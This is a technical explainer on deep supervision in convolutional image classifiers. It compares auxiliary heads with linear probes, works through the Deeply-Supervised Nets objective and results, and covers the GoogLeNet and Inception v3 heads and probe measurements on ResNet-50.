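# Supervising the hidden layers of convolutional networks to make their features readable

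## Hidden layers and what it means to read them

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of the object in it, by passing the image through a stack of layers. The layers between the input image and the output are its hidden layers. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and a training procedure then adjusts their numerical weights until the network's predictions on example images are close to correct. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different design, have taken over since 2021.

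Training usually measures error only at the final output. The hidden layers learn whatever features help reduce that error, and people find these features hard to interpret. Deep supervision adds small classifiers to hidden layers and trains the network on their errors too. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a way to make hidden layers easier to train and more transparent. However, "transparent" can mean several things, and a layer can be transparent in one sense but not another.

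### A small image classifier

A network might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph is a grid of 32 × 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

The first layer is a convolution. Each of its filters is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights that slides over the image. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the image values beneath them, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. Each filter fits at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of responses. One filter's output is a channel of the layer, and the grid is that channel's feature map. The lecture's example has six filters, so the layer has six channels. The network then replaces every negative response with zero, a step called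 ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole stack would amount to a single linear classifier.

Max pooling shrinks each feature map by dividing it into 2 × 2 squares and keeping the largest number in each, so a square holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a 6. This reduces the six maps to 14 × 14 and makes them less sensitive to small shifts of the object in the photograph.

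A second convolution processes the six maps in the same way that the first processed the three colours. Its ten filters, each with 5 × 5 × 6 weights, produce ten 10 × 10 maps, which pooling reduces to 5 × 5, leaving 250 numbers. Each number depends on a 16 × 16 patch of the photograph, a quarter of its area. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters in trained networks often respond to edges at a particular angle or to pairs of opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters, and are harder to visualize.

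The last part is a linear classifier. For each of the ten classes, it multiplies the 250 numbers by that class's 250 weights, then adds the products and a bias to get a score. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Because the classifier can only weigh and add, it works well only if the earlier layers have arranged the features so that a weighted sum can tell the classes apart. How well a weighted sum of a layer's features can do this is called the layer's linear separability.

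### How the error reaches the early layers

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the scores are bad. Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph of a cat scores 3 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one: about 62% for cat, 37% for dog and 1% for truck. The loss usually used with softmax, cross-entropy, is higher when the right class gets a lower probability. The hinge loss, used by a classifier called the support vector machine (SVM), is zero once the right class beats every other class by a fixed margin, say 1, whereas cross-entropy can always fall a little further. Here cat beats truck by 4, which adds nothing to the hinge loss, but beats dog by only 0.5, which adds 0.5. Softmax is better for a person who wants to read the scores. *Linear classification*, a summary of course notes, describes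 SVM scores as uncalibrated and possibly hard to interpret.

Backpropagation computes the gradient of each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Training then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation starts at the loss and goes backwards, one operation at a time. At each operation, it multiplies the gradient arriving from the output side by a local gradient, which measures how strongly the operation's output responds to its input. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the sigmoid, an older alternative to ReLU that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Where the sigmoid's output is 0.73, its local gradient is 0.73 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.2, so an arriving gradient of 1 becomes about 0.2. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest of its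 four inputs and none to the other three.

The gradient of a first-layer filter contains a factor for every step between that filter and the output, so the loss affects early layers only indirectly. Their weights change according to how the later layers currently use their features, and the later weights are random at the start of training. The loss doesn't require the first layer to produce any particular kind of feature. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observe that cross-entropy acts directly only on the last layer, and that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

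Long products can also shrink to almost nothing. Ten sigmoid steps, each with a local gradient of 0.2, multiply to about one ten-millionth if the weights in between neither enlarge nor reduce the result. The early layers then receive corrections so small that they hardly learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. With factors above one, the gradient can explode instead. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) reports that gradients tend to vanish from the fourth layer downwards in an 8-layer model, and that they decay every three to four layers in a 13-layer one.

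Vanishing gradients are a weaker reason to supervise hidden layers than they were in 2014. ReLU has a local gradient of exactly 1 for positive inputs. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, a talk looking back on their method, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) list residual connections (shortcuts around layers) and several kinds of normalization among the later aids to training. The claim about transparency needs its own evidence whether or not gradients vanish.

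### Auxiliary heads and linear probes

An auxiliary head is a small classifier or other predictor that takes a hidden layer's features as input. In the example, a head on the first layer could take the six pooled maps, 1,176 numbers in all, and compute ten class scores from them. Training adds the head's own loss, called the companion loss, to the loss at the network's output.

The gradient of the companion loss flows back into the trunk, the main network that runs from the input to the final output. The first layer's features go to both the second convolution and the head, so the gradients returning from the two add up. If 4 comes back along one path and 2 along the other, the layer receives 6. The layer is therefore corrected by a classifier directly above it as well as by the distant final output. Layers higher in the trunk receive no gradient from this head. Engineers can remove the head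 after training, and the trunk keeps the weights that the head helped to shape. However, *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers may lower performance in very deep networks.

A linear probe can have the same inputs, softmax and cross-entropy loss as such a head. But Alain and Bengio block the gradient between the probe and the trunk, so fitting the probe changes only the probe's own weights. They compare probes to thermometers, and in their diagrams they mark the blocked connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction.

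A probe's score means something different from an auxiliary head's because the blocked connection keeps the probe from changing the network. Suppose a linear classifier on the first layer labels 70% of new photographs correctly. If it is a probe on an ordinary network, the score describes features that the network learned for other reasons. If it is an auxiliary head, training shaped the layer to raise that score, so a good result mostly confirms that the training worked. A fair comparison of networks with and without deep supervision would train new probes on both.

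Probes can test for any labelled factor, not just the classes the network learned to predict. Researchers now also use them on language models. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of lines in a piece of code from a model's hidden states.

### Three meanings of "readable"

Interpretability remains ill-defined, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), and researchers often treat it as one property when it is several. A very demanding version is simulatability, which requires that a person can inspect the entire model and calculate its output. Convolutional networks fall far short of this. Even in the small classifier above, the first convolution alone takes 352,800 multiplications per photograph. People who want to read hidden layers settle for less, and they can mean at least three different things by reading them.

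**The class label can be predicted from the layer.** To measure this, a researcher fits a linear probe to the layer and counts its errors on new images. Companion losses for classification train for this property directly. This is a weak kind of readability, because the probe may need all 1,176 numbers at once, and a person may understand none of them. A probe can even do well on a layer that has learned nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

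**Single channels match concepts that people can name.** *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures this by comparing where a channel responds strongly with the image regions that people have labelled "lamp", "wheel" and so on. A channel is a concept detector if its strong responses overlap enough with the regions for one concept, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The score depends on the list of labels, because a channel that matches a concept missing from the list does not count.

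The same researchers built a layer that keeps all its information about the class and loses most of its concept detectors. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, which they had trained to recognize scenes. Then they replaced its 256 channels with 256 mixtures of those channels, using a random rotation. A miniature version shows why this does no harm to classification. Imagine four channels that respond to lamps, wheels, faces and grass. Replace them with four mixtures, each equal to half of a sum with different signs:

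- lamp + wheel + face + grass
- lamp − wheel + face − grass
- lamp + wheel − face − grass
- lamp − wheel − face + grass

Every mixture now responds to at least two unrelated things. But adding the four mixtures and halving the result recovers the original lamp value exactly, and a linear classifier computes weighted sums of this kind. In the real experiment, the rotated layer had exactly the same discriminative power as the original, because the next layer can undo the rotation, but 80% fewer concepts had a detector. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

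The rotated layer is artificial, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces layers like it. In deep supervision, a linear head can compensate for a rotation through its own weights, so it can reach the same companion loss on the scrambled layer as on the one with lamp and wheel channels. The head's loss alone therefore does not favor channels that people can name. If deep supervision produces such channels anyway, something else must contribute, perhaps ReLU and pooling, which act on each channel separately.

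**One can see how the layer affects the final decision.** This meaning is the closest of the three to the inventors' wording. The abstract of the published paper, *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2015), uses the phrase "transparency in the effect intermediate layers have on overall classification" and lists the discriminativeness of the features as a separate concern. One way to measure the effect is to set a channel to zero and record how far the final class score falls. Another is to compute the gradient of that score with respect to the channel, which estimates the effect of a small change in the channel.

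An auxiliary head's weights show how the head uses the layer's features, but the trunk above may use them differently. For example, the head might recognize trucks by a channel that responds to grey road, while the later layers rely on a channel that responds to wheels. A probe has the same limitation, because it can predict the label from features that the rest of the network ignores.

Much work on interpretability does not examine the hidden layers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. An end-of-network explanation is a post-hoc method that explains a trained network's final output, for example with a heatmap marking the image pixels most relevant to the prediction. The viewer must then judge whether the marked region makes sense.

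## Deeply-supervised nets: a classifier on every hidden layer

Chen-Yu Lee, Saining Xie, Patrick Gallagher and Zhuowen Tu of the University of California, San Diego, and Zhengyou Zhang of Microsoft Research proposed deeply-supervised nets in a paper first posted in September 2014. The final version appeared in the 2015 proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, and some of its numbers differ from those in the first. Lee and colleagues wanted an auxiliary head on every hidden layer, and they expected this to make the hidden layers more transparent. GoogLeNet, a larger network from about the same time, had only two auxiliary heads.

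Lee and colleagues reason that a classifier does better when its input features are discriminative, meaning that they differ clearly from class to class. The accuracy of a small classifier on a hidden layer is therefore a rough measure of how good that layer's features are. Linear probing records this accuracy without changing the network, whereas Lee and colleagues send the small classifier's error back into the layer to adjust its filters and improve the classifier. They liken each small classifier's output to what the network would have produced if it had ended at that layer.

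Researchers had put temporary classifiers on hidden layers before. In greedy layer-wise pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues studied in 2007, one trains the first layer with a classifier on top, then adds a second layer and trains that, and so on. One then trains the whole network on the final error. Each layer therefore first learns its features before the layers that will use them exist. In a deeply-supervised net, all the layers and classifiers train together from the start.

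In slides from 2015, Lee and colleagues call supervised layer-wise pre-training essentially ineffective. Pre-training in general looks more effective in their own comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network with layer-wise pre-training misclassifies 0.43% of the test digits, the second-best result in the table after the deeply-supervised net's 0.39%.

### The objective

Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

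‖w_out‖² + L + Σₘ αₘ [‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ − γ]₊

The first two terms concern the final output, and an ordinary network with an SVM as its last layer has them too. The sum over m adds one companion term for each hidden layer. The symbols have these meanings:

- w_out is the list of weights of the final classifier, and ‖w_out‖² is the sum of their squares.
- L is the loss at the final output.
- wₘ is the list of weights of the head on hidden layer m.
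- ℓₘ is the companion loss of that head, which follows the same formula as L but uses the features of layer m.
- γ is a threshold below which the head counts as good enough.
- αₘ sets how much the head on layer m matters compared with the final output.
- [ ]₊ keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, like ReLU.

L depends on all the filters of the trunk, and each ℓₘ depends on those up to layer m, although the filters do not appear as a separate term.

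Both losses are squared hinge losses with a margin of 1. Each wrong class adds the square of its shortfall from that margin, where the ordinary hinge loss would add the shortfall itself. Large mistakes therefore count for much more than small ones. For example, a shortfall of 2 adds 4, while a shortfall of 0.4 adds 0.16.

Suppose the head on some hidden layer scores a photograph of a cat 2.0 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0.3 for truck. The cat score exceeds the truck score by 1.7, which is more than the required margin of 1, so truck adds nothing to the companion loss. It exceeds the dog score by only 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the margin, so the companion loss is 0.4² = 0.16. If ‖wₘ‖² is 0.5, γ is 0.5 and αₘ is 0.1, the bracket contains 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.5 = 0.16, and the companion term adds 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 to the objective.

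If training lowers the dog score to 1.0, cat leads by the full margin and the companion loss is zero. The bracket is then zero too, so the term and its gradient vanish and the head stops changing the layer's weights. With a higher threshold, this would happen sooner. If γ were 0.6, the bracket would reach zero when cat led dog by about 0.68.

The term ‖wₘ‖² keeps the head from reducing its hinge loss just by scaling up its weights. Doubling all the head's weights would double all its scores, so that cat would beat dog by 1.2 and the hinge loss would fall to zero without any improvement in the features. But it would also raise ‖wₘ‖² from 0.5 to 2.0, and the bracket would grow from 0.16 to 1.5. The head therefore does better with small weights on features that separate the classes well. However, the trunk can still make its features larger. For images that the head already gets right, this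 lowers the companion loss without making the classes any easier to tell apart. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that the experiments also used, should limit this, but a low companion loss is still only indirect evidence of good features.

Lee and colleagues intended the threshold to keep training focused on the final output, so they require only a "satisfactory" level of performance from each hidden layer. They also phase out the heads by shrinking αₘ during training. On MNIST, αₘ equals 0.1 × (1 − t/N), where t is the number of epochs (passes through the training images) completed and N is the total. With their setting of N = 110, αₘ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 after 55 epochs and to 0.01 after 99.

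### Where the heads sat and how long they lasted

The networks in the experiments had fewer heads than the formula implies. For MNIST, Lee and colleagues put a head on each of the network's two convolutional layers but none on its third hidden layer, which had 500 units. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they built on Network in Network, which follows each ordinary convolution with two layers of 1 × 1 filters that mix the channels at each position separately. They put heads on the three ordinary convolutions but not on the six mixing layers. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used an 8-layer network with a single head, on the fourth convolutional layer.

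Lee and colleagues used softmax instead of hinge losses in the heads for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for SVHN, a set of house-number digits. They explain on their code page that the hinge loss had trouble converging with more than ten classes in the software they used. They discarded all the heads after training.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set αₘ to 0.001 throughout and the thresholds to 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4 for the three layers. The companion terms vanished after 100 of the 400 epochs, and the error at the final output alone shaped the filters for the remaining 300. By the formula, a companion term would come back if its bracket rose above zero again, which kept the layers from drifting too far from features that suited the heads. But within that limit, the later training also shaped the first layer's features, so one cannot credit them all to the heads.

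Phasing out the heads may not be essential. In *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) found that keeping αₘ fixed while training more recent networks works about as well as switching the heads off.

### Does a good hidden layer lead to a good output?

Features that suit a classifier on a hidden layer may not be the ones that later layers need, and only the final output matters when the network is used. Lee and colleagues raise this concern and respond with a mathematical argument and experiments.

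The argument begins with the paper's Lemma 1. Suppose the head on layer m has reached its threshold, so that ‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ ≤ γ. By the lemma, any later hidden layer can also reach the threshold with suitable weights. The proof has every layer in between copy its input unchanged and gives the later head the same weights as the earlier one. A convolution can copy a channel with a filter that has a 1 at its centre for that channel and zeros everywhere else. ReLU leaves the copied values unchanged because they are already zero or positive. The later head therefore receives the same features and gives the same scores, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3 in the example above.

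The lemma shows only that good weights for the later layers exist. Training starts from random weights and follows the gradient downhill, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will reach the copying weights or any equally good ones. The lemma therefore doesn't fully support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a good solution for the companion terms is also a good one for the output.

Later in 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used the same copying argument, but found that training often fails to reach the solution that copying makes possible. A 34-layer network can do everything an 18-layer one can, since its 16 extra layers could copy their input. But when He and colleagues trained both on ImageNet, the 34-layer network had the higher error on new images, 28.54% against 27.94%, and also did worse on the training images throughout training.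 They argue that vanishing gradients were probably not to blame, because the gradients in these networks had a healthy size. To make copying easy, they added shortcuts that carry a block's input around it and add it to the block's output, so that a block whose weights are all zero passes its input along. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer one's was 27.88%. The experiment shows that training may not find a solution even when the network could represent it. It does not show that deep supervision fails, because none of these networks had auxiliary heads.

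The proof also assumes that later layers have enough capacity to copy the output of earlier ones. The paper's formal definition of a layer includes pooling, which discards values that no later layer can restore. In the CIFAR-10 network, the 192 channels of the first convolution pass through a layer with 96 channels before they reach the second convolution, so an exact copy is impossible there even without pooling.

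The second part of the argument is about speed. Call the output part of the objective P and the companion part Q. Lee and colleagues assume that both are strongly convex near a set of weights W* that is best for both. A function F is λ-strongly convex if, for any two sets of weights W and W′,

F(W′) ≥ F(W) + ⟨g, W′ − W⟩ + (λ/2)‖W′ − W‖²

where g is the gradient at W. The first two terms on the right describe a straight slope, and the last one requires the function to curve upwards from that slope at least as much as a parabola does. For a single weight, F(w) = (λ/2)w² meets the condition exactly. A larger λ means a steeper bowl, in which the gradient points more forcefully towards the bottom.

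If P has curvature λ₁ and Q has curvature λ₂, their sum has curvature λ₁ + λ₂. A known result on gradient descent then gives a limit on how far the weights can still be from W* after T steps. The expected squared distance is at most

12G² / ((λ₁ + λ₂)²T)

where G² bounds the expected squared size of the gradients. The companion terms make the denominator larger and the limit tighter. If λ₂ were twice λ₁, the factor (λ₁ + λ₂)² would be nine times as large as λ₁² alone. The theorem in the paper expresses the gain as being of the order of 1 + λ₂²/λ₁², which is 5 in this case and agrees up to a constant factor. Lee and colleagues expect λ₂ to be much larger than λ₁ in general and the gain to be correspondingly great.

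Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the objective of a deep network is far from convex, and they call local strong convexity "a very loose assumption". The predicted gain also disappears wherever every bracket in their formula is below zero, because Q is then zero and flat, and with no curvature λ₂ is zero. They report that the companion terms often do go to zero during training. The theorem also compares two upper limits, and a lower upper limit does not guarantee a smaller actual distance. At best, then, the theorem gives a reason to expect faster progress early in training, while the heads are still active.

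The analysis also requires the same weights to be best for both the output and the companion terms. Lee and colleagues find this "not unreasonable" because many different sets of weights bring the training error close to zero, so one may as well look among them for a set that also works well for the heads. Whether this lowers accuracy on new images has to be tested experimentally.

### What the experiments found

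On MNIST, Lee and colleagues found that companion losses lowered the test error with both SVM and softmax classifiers. Their best network misclassified 0.39% of the test digits, against 0.45% for Maxout Networks, the closest rival in the 2014 version of the paper. That is a difference of six digits out of 10,000, which is very weak evidence that their network is better, because retraining the same network from different random weights can also shift the count by a few digits.

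The other datasets leave more room for improvement. The table's baseline is Network in Network, the design Lee and colleagues used for their trunk. The figures are percentages of test images misclassified. "Augmentation" means training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images as well as the originals.

| Dataset | Network in Network | Deeply-supervised, 2014 version | Deeply-supervised, 2015 version |
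|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.41 | 9.78 | 9.69 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 8.81 | 8.22 | 7.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.68 | 34.57 | 34.57 |
| SVHN | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The two versions of the paper give different figures for CIFAR-10, and Lee and colleagues give a third on their code page, an expected error of 9.65% or better without augmentation. These differences are small compared with the gap to the baseline. The gains are modest but consistent, and each result was the lowest published error that Lee and colleagues knew of at the time. The baseline figures come from another group's paper, so differences in settings may account for part of the gap.

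Lee and colleagues also trained networks with 8 and 11 layers on ImageNet. At both depths, the network with companion supervision had the lower error.

Much of the benefit seems to come from better generalization. On MNIST, the ordinary network and the deeply-supervised one both reached nearly zero training error, but the deeply-supervised one made fewer mistakes on new digits. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the companion loss as a kind of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. The effect was larger with less data, and they report a gain of 26% with only 500 training digits. But the comparison was between a deeply-supervised net with SVM classifiers and an ordinary network with softmax, so the gain reflects both the heads and the different loss.

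In the 2014 version, Lee and colleagues also report faster training, especially with few training images. Consistent with this, they found that the gradients in the first convolutional layer had 4.55 times as much variance with deep supervision as without. In their later slides, they describe the gradients as larger without any increase in the learning rate, the setting that scales every weight update. Some increase is expected, because the first layer now receives gradients from its own head as well as from the rest of the network. Larger gradients are useful only if they point in a good direction, and the lower test errors suggest that these did.

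Training the hidden layers of these networks to predict the class did not harm the output, but in some later networks it did. When Sun and colleagues attached simple classifiers at two places in ResNet-18, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.17 percentage points. With more complex classifiers, made of the same kind of blocks as the main network, accuracy rose by 0.60 points. One explanation they cite is that early layers lack the coarse features needed to classify a whole image. A complex classifier can compute those features itself, whereas a simple one forces the layer below to supply them, and that layer may then lose information that later layers could have used.

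Anyone who wants readable layers therefore faces a tradeoff in choosing the head. A simple head directly pushes the layer to separate the classes, which may reduce accuracy in a modern network. A complex head is less likely to reduce accuracy, but it does more of the separating itself, so we learn less about the layer from its success.

### The evidence for transparency

Lee and colleagues' only evidence about what a person can see in a hidden layer is one figure. They ran one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a deeply-supervised net and an ordinary one, then displayed feature maps from the first convolutional layer of each, showing only the strongest 30% of the responses in each map. They judged the maps from the deeply-supervised net "more intuitive".

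"Deeply-Supervised Nets" does not define "intuitive" or measure it. No one outside the team rated the maps, and no one tested whether people could use them for a task such as guessing the class of the photograph. The judgment comes from the people who invented the method, and they knew which network had produced each map. It would have been easy to shuffle the two networks' maps and have people rate them without knowing which was which.

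The figure is limited because it shows only the first layer. A filter there covers just 5 × 5 pixels, so it can respond to an edge, a colour or a bit of texture, but not to a wheel or a face. At this level, more intuitive maps probably show something like a clearer outline of the object. That may be a real improvement, but the features people find hardest to interpret are in deeper layers.

The display also hides the weaker 70% of the responses. Lee and colleagues did this for both networks, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. But the later layers still receive the weak positive responses, and a map that looks clean in the figure may contain a good deal of clutter that the network uses. Because the figure compares only one network of each kind, it also can't separate the effect of the heads from the effect of the random starting weights.

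The companion loss does not favor channels that are readable on their own, since a linear head can compensate for a rotation of the channels. This applies directly to the CIFAR-10 network, where the heads took their input from the convolutions before ReLU.

Lee and colleagues use "transparent" in more than one sense. In the introduction to the 2014 version, they list "reduced transparency and discriminativeness of the features learned at hidden layers" among the problems of deep learning, and say that early features in particular can be opaque. Here transparency is about what the features mean. In the abstract of that version, it is about how the intermediate layers relate to the overall classification, and in the published abstract, it is about how those layers affect the classification. In both abstracts, they also apply the word to the learning process.

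The feature maps are relevant only to the first of these meanings. They show which parts of a photograph a channel responds to, but not how later layers use the response. Test errors do not show this either, because they reflect the improvement of the whole network rather than what any one layer contributes.

The method's claim to transparency is strongest in the third meaning. An ordinary network has a single loss, which doesn't show which layers are improving. In a deeply-supervised net, each head has its own loss, so an engineer can follow how well each supervised layer predicts the class during training. This helps locate where training has stalled. But each loss is one number for a whole layer, which a linear probe could also provide, and it doesn't show what the layer's features are.

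### How the inventors describe it ten years later

In 2025, the AISTATS conference gave the paper its Test of Time Award, which honours work published ten years earlier. In their award slides, Lee and colleagues list "interpretable feature learning" among the challenges of training deeper networks in 2013, along with vanishing gradients, slow convergence and choosing settings such as the learning rate. They repeat the comparison of feature maps and the conclusion that deep supervision makes them more intuitive. They add no new measurement, although researchers had by then developed several ways to test such a claim.

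Lee and colleagues don't mention interpretability in their goals or their conclusion. Their two goals are to combat vanishing gradients and to encourage more discriminative features. In the conclusion they name four benefits of deep supervision: it regularizes shallow networks, eases the training of deep ones, allows different kinds of loss at different layers, and makes early exit possible. With early exit, a network can answer from an intermediate head when there is no time to run the remaining layers. This requires keeping the heads after training, which the original method does not do.

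Others describe the paper in much the same way. Announcing the award, UC San Diego (2025) credits the method with combating vanishing and exploding gradients. NYU, where Xie is now an assistant professor, mentions vanishing gradients and more discriminative features. *Deep supervision* had by then become its own research topic, and *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) reports a consensus that it improves performance by relieving the vanishing gradient problem, among other strengths.

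Even that benefit has become less important for image classification. Sun and colleagues observe that modern classification networks usually converge without auxiliary classifiers and rarely have them. Deep supervision has remained more useful in other tasks. Lee and colleagues cite YOLOv7, a 2023 object detector that would train well without deep supervision but is considerably more accurate with it.

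## Inception and ResNet-50: auxiliary heads and measuring probes

GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google, won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. It had 22 layers with weights, and its designers attached auxiliary heads to two hidden layers because they worried that the gradient might not reach the early layers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) argues that the middle layers of a deep network should produce very discriminative features, because shallower networks already did well on ImageNet. The designers expected the heads to encourage this, strengthen the gradient and provide some regularization.

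### The heads of GoogLeNet

The trunk of GoogLeNet consists mainly of nine Inception modules. Each module applies filters of several sizes to the same input and stacks the resulting channels. One head takes the output of the third module, which has 512 channels, and the other takes the output of the sixth, which has 528. Both heads process their input in the same steps:

- Average pooling reduces each 14 × 14 feature map to 4 × 4.
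- A convolution with 128 filters of size 1 × 1 mixes the channels and leaves 4 × 4 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, which then go through ReLU.
- A fully connected layer computes 1,024 different weighted sums of these numbers, and ReLU follows again.
- During training, dropout sets a random 70% of the results to zero, which keeps the head from relying on just a few of them.
- A linear classifier with softmax gives a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

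Training minimizes L + 0.3 ℓ₁ + 0.3 ℓ₂, where L is the loss at the final output and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the companion losses. If L, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are 2.0, 3.0 and 2.5, the total is 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.75 = 3.65. The factor of 0.3 scales down the gradients that flow from the heads into the trunk. The designers discarded both heads after training.

GoogLeNet's auxiliary heads are complex. The lower one has about 3.2 million weights, nearly half as many as the entire trunk, so a low companion loss is no evidence that the third module's features are linearly separable.

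### Did the heads help early training?

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, compared training with and without auxiliary heads. The heads did not speed up early training; the two networks progressed almost identically until both had reached high accuracy, and the one with heads pulled slightly ahead only near the end. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two heads did not harm the final result. Szegedy had also worked on GoogLeNet, and he and his colleagues concluded that the original idea that heads help low-level features develop was "most likely misplaced".

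Szegedy and colleagues argue that the heads act as a regularizer instead. They point out that the trunk's own classifier does better if the head contains dropout or batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range during training. For example, adding batch normalization to the head's fully connected layer lowered the error of their best network from 21.6% to 21.2%. Both networks in this comparison had a head, so it doesn't show the effect of adding one. The dropout result supports their argument better, because dropout is an established regularizer. Batch normalization was still only conjectured to be one, and they cite this same experiment as weak evidence for that conjecture.

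Their conclusion fits what Lee and colleagues found on MNIST, but fits less well with the faster training Lee and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that batch normalization, which was not available in 2014, had since made weak gradients less of a problem.

The final network, Inception v3, kept a single auxiliary head, on the last layer with 17 × 17 feature maps. Szegedy and colleagues judged the heads by accuracy alone, so they may have missed any changes the heads made to the features of lower layers.

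### Placing heads where the gradient is small

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* gives no general rule for where to put a head. Wang, Lee, Tu and Lazebnik, two of whom helped invent deeply-supervised nets, propose one in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*. They first train the network for 10 to 50 iterations with only the final output's loss, and record the average gradient size in each layer. They then add a head directly after the layer where this average falls below 10⁻⁷.

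A network with eight convolutional layers had an auxiliary head after the fourth, and a network with 13 had heads after the fourth, seventh and tenth. Each head was a small network with a convolution and several fully connected layers, because the lower layers' features proved too noisy to classify directly. The weight on the heads' loss started at 0.3 and shrank during training.

The 8-layer network with one head misclassified 33.8% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 34.7% for a network of the same structure without a head. Wang and colleagues trained the one without a head using an older remedy for weak gradients, in which they first trained a 5-layer network and then reused its weights. That took about six days in total, while training with the head took about five. The head was therefore at least as good as the older remedy, but the experiment does not show how much it improved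 on ordinary training. The 13-layer network misclassified 31.8% of the images, but Wang and colleagues trained it only with heads, so there is no version without them for comparison.

The threshold of 10⁻⁷ also depends on the initial weights. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from a distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and such small weights shrink the gradient at every layer. The rule might add no heads to a network like the 34-layer one of He and colleagues, whose gradients had a healthy size without any. Layers can still be hard to read when gradients are healthy, and the rule would not add heads to them.

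### Measuring a layer without changing it

To find out what heads do to a layer, one needs to know what the layer would be like without them. Alain and Bengio measured this with linear probes. For a layer k with features hₖ, the probe computes

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

where W has one row of weights for each class and b has one bias for each class. A command in the software, "stop gradient", blocks the gradient between the probe and the trunk. If the network has already finished training, one can also store its features on disk and fit the probe to those. Alain and Bengio found this much faster for ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers: the computer could process about 6,000 stored examples per second, against about 100 when it had to run the network each time.

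Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. A high error on the training images therefore reflects the features, not a failure to find the best probe. This is one reason Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes to probes with several layers.

A probe measures how much of a layer's information about the class a linear classifier can use, not how much the layer contains. Each layer computes its features from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the class than that layer did. By this rule, the data processing inequality, the original pixels are at least as informative as any hidden layer. If probes do better on later layers, it is because those layers present the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as a long string of digits and letters.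 The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

One layer of Inception v3 has 426,320 features, so a full probe for 1,000 classes would need 426 million weights, while the whole network has fewer than 25 million. A probe that large might also memorize the training images. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each Inception v3 probe a fixed set of 1,000 randomly chosen features from its layer. This favors smaller layers, because 1,000 features are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but a tiny fraction of one with 426,320. In ResNet-50, they pooled each feature map to a single number, which reduced the last block's 7 × 7 × 2,048 features to 2,048. This keeps every channel but discards where in the image it responded.

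### What the probes found in ResNet-50 and Inception v3

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. The errors below are the fraction of validation images each probe misclassified. Random guessing would give 0.999.

| Probe after block | Channels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
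| 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The later probes have more channels, which could explain part of the improvement but can't explain all of it. Between blocks 8 and 13, the error falls from 0.77 to 0.51 even though the number of channels stays at 1,024. When the number of channels doubles between blocks 7 and 8, the error rises very slightly.

ResNet-50 has no auxiliary heads. Its middle layers became better and better suited to a linear classifier, although no loss directly trained them for this. Alain and Bengio call the regularity of the trend surprising and leave its cause to later work.

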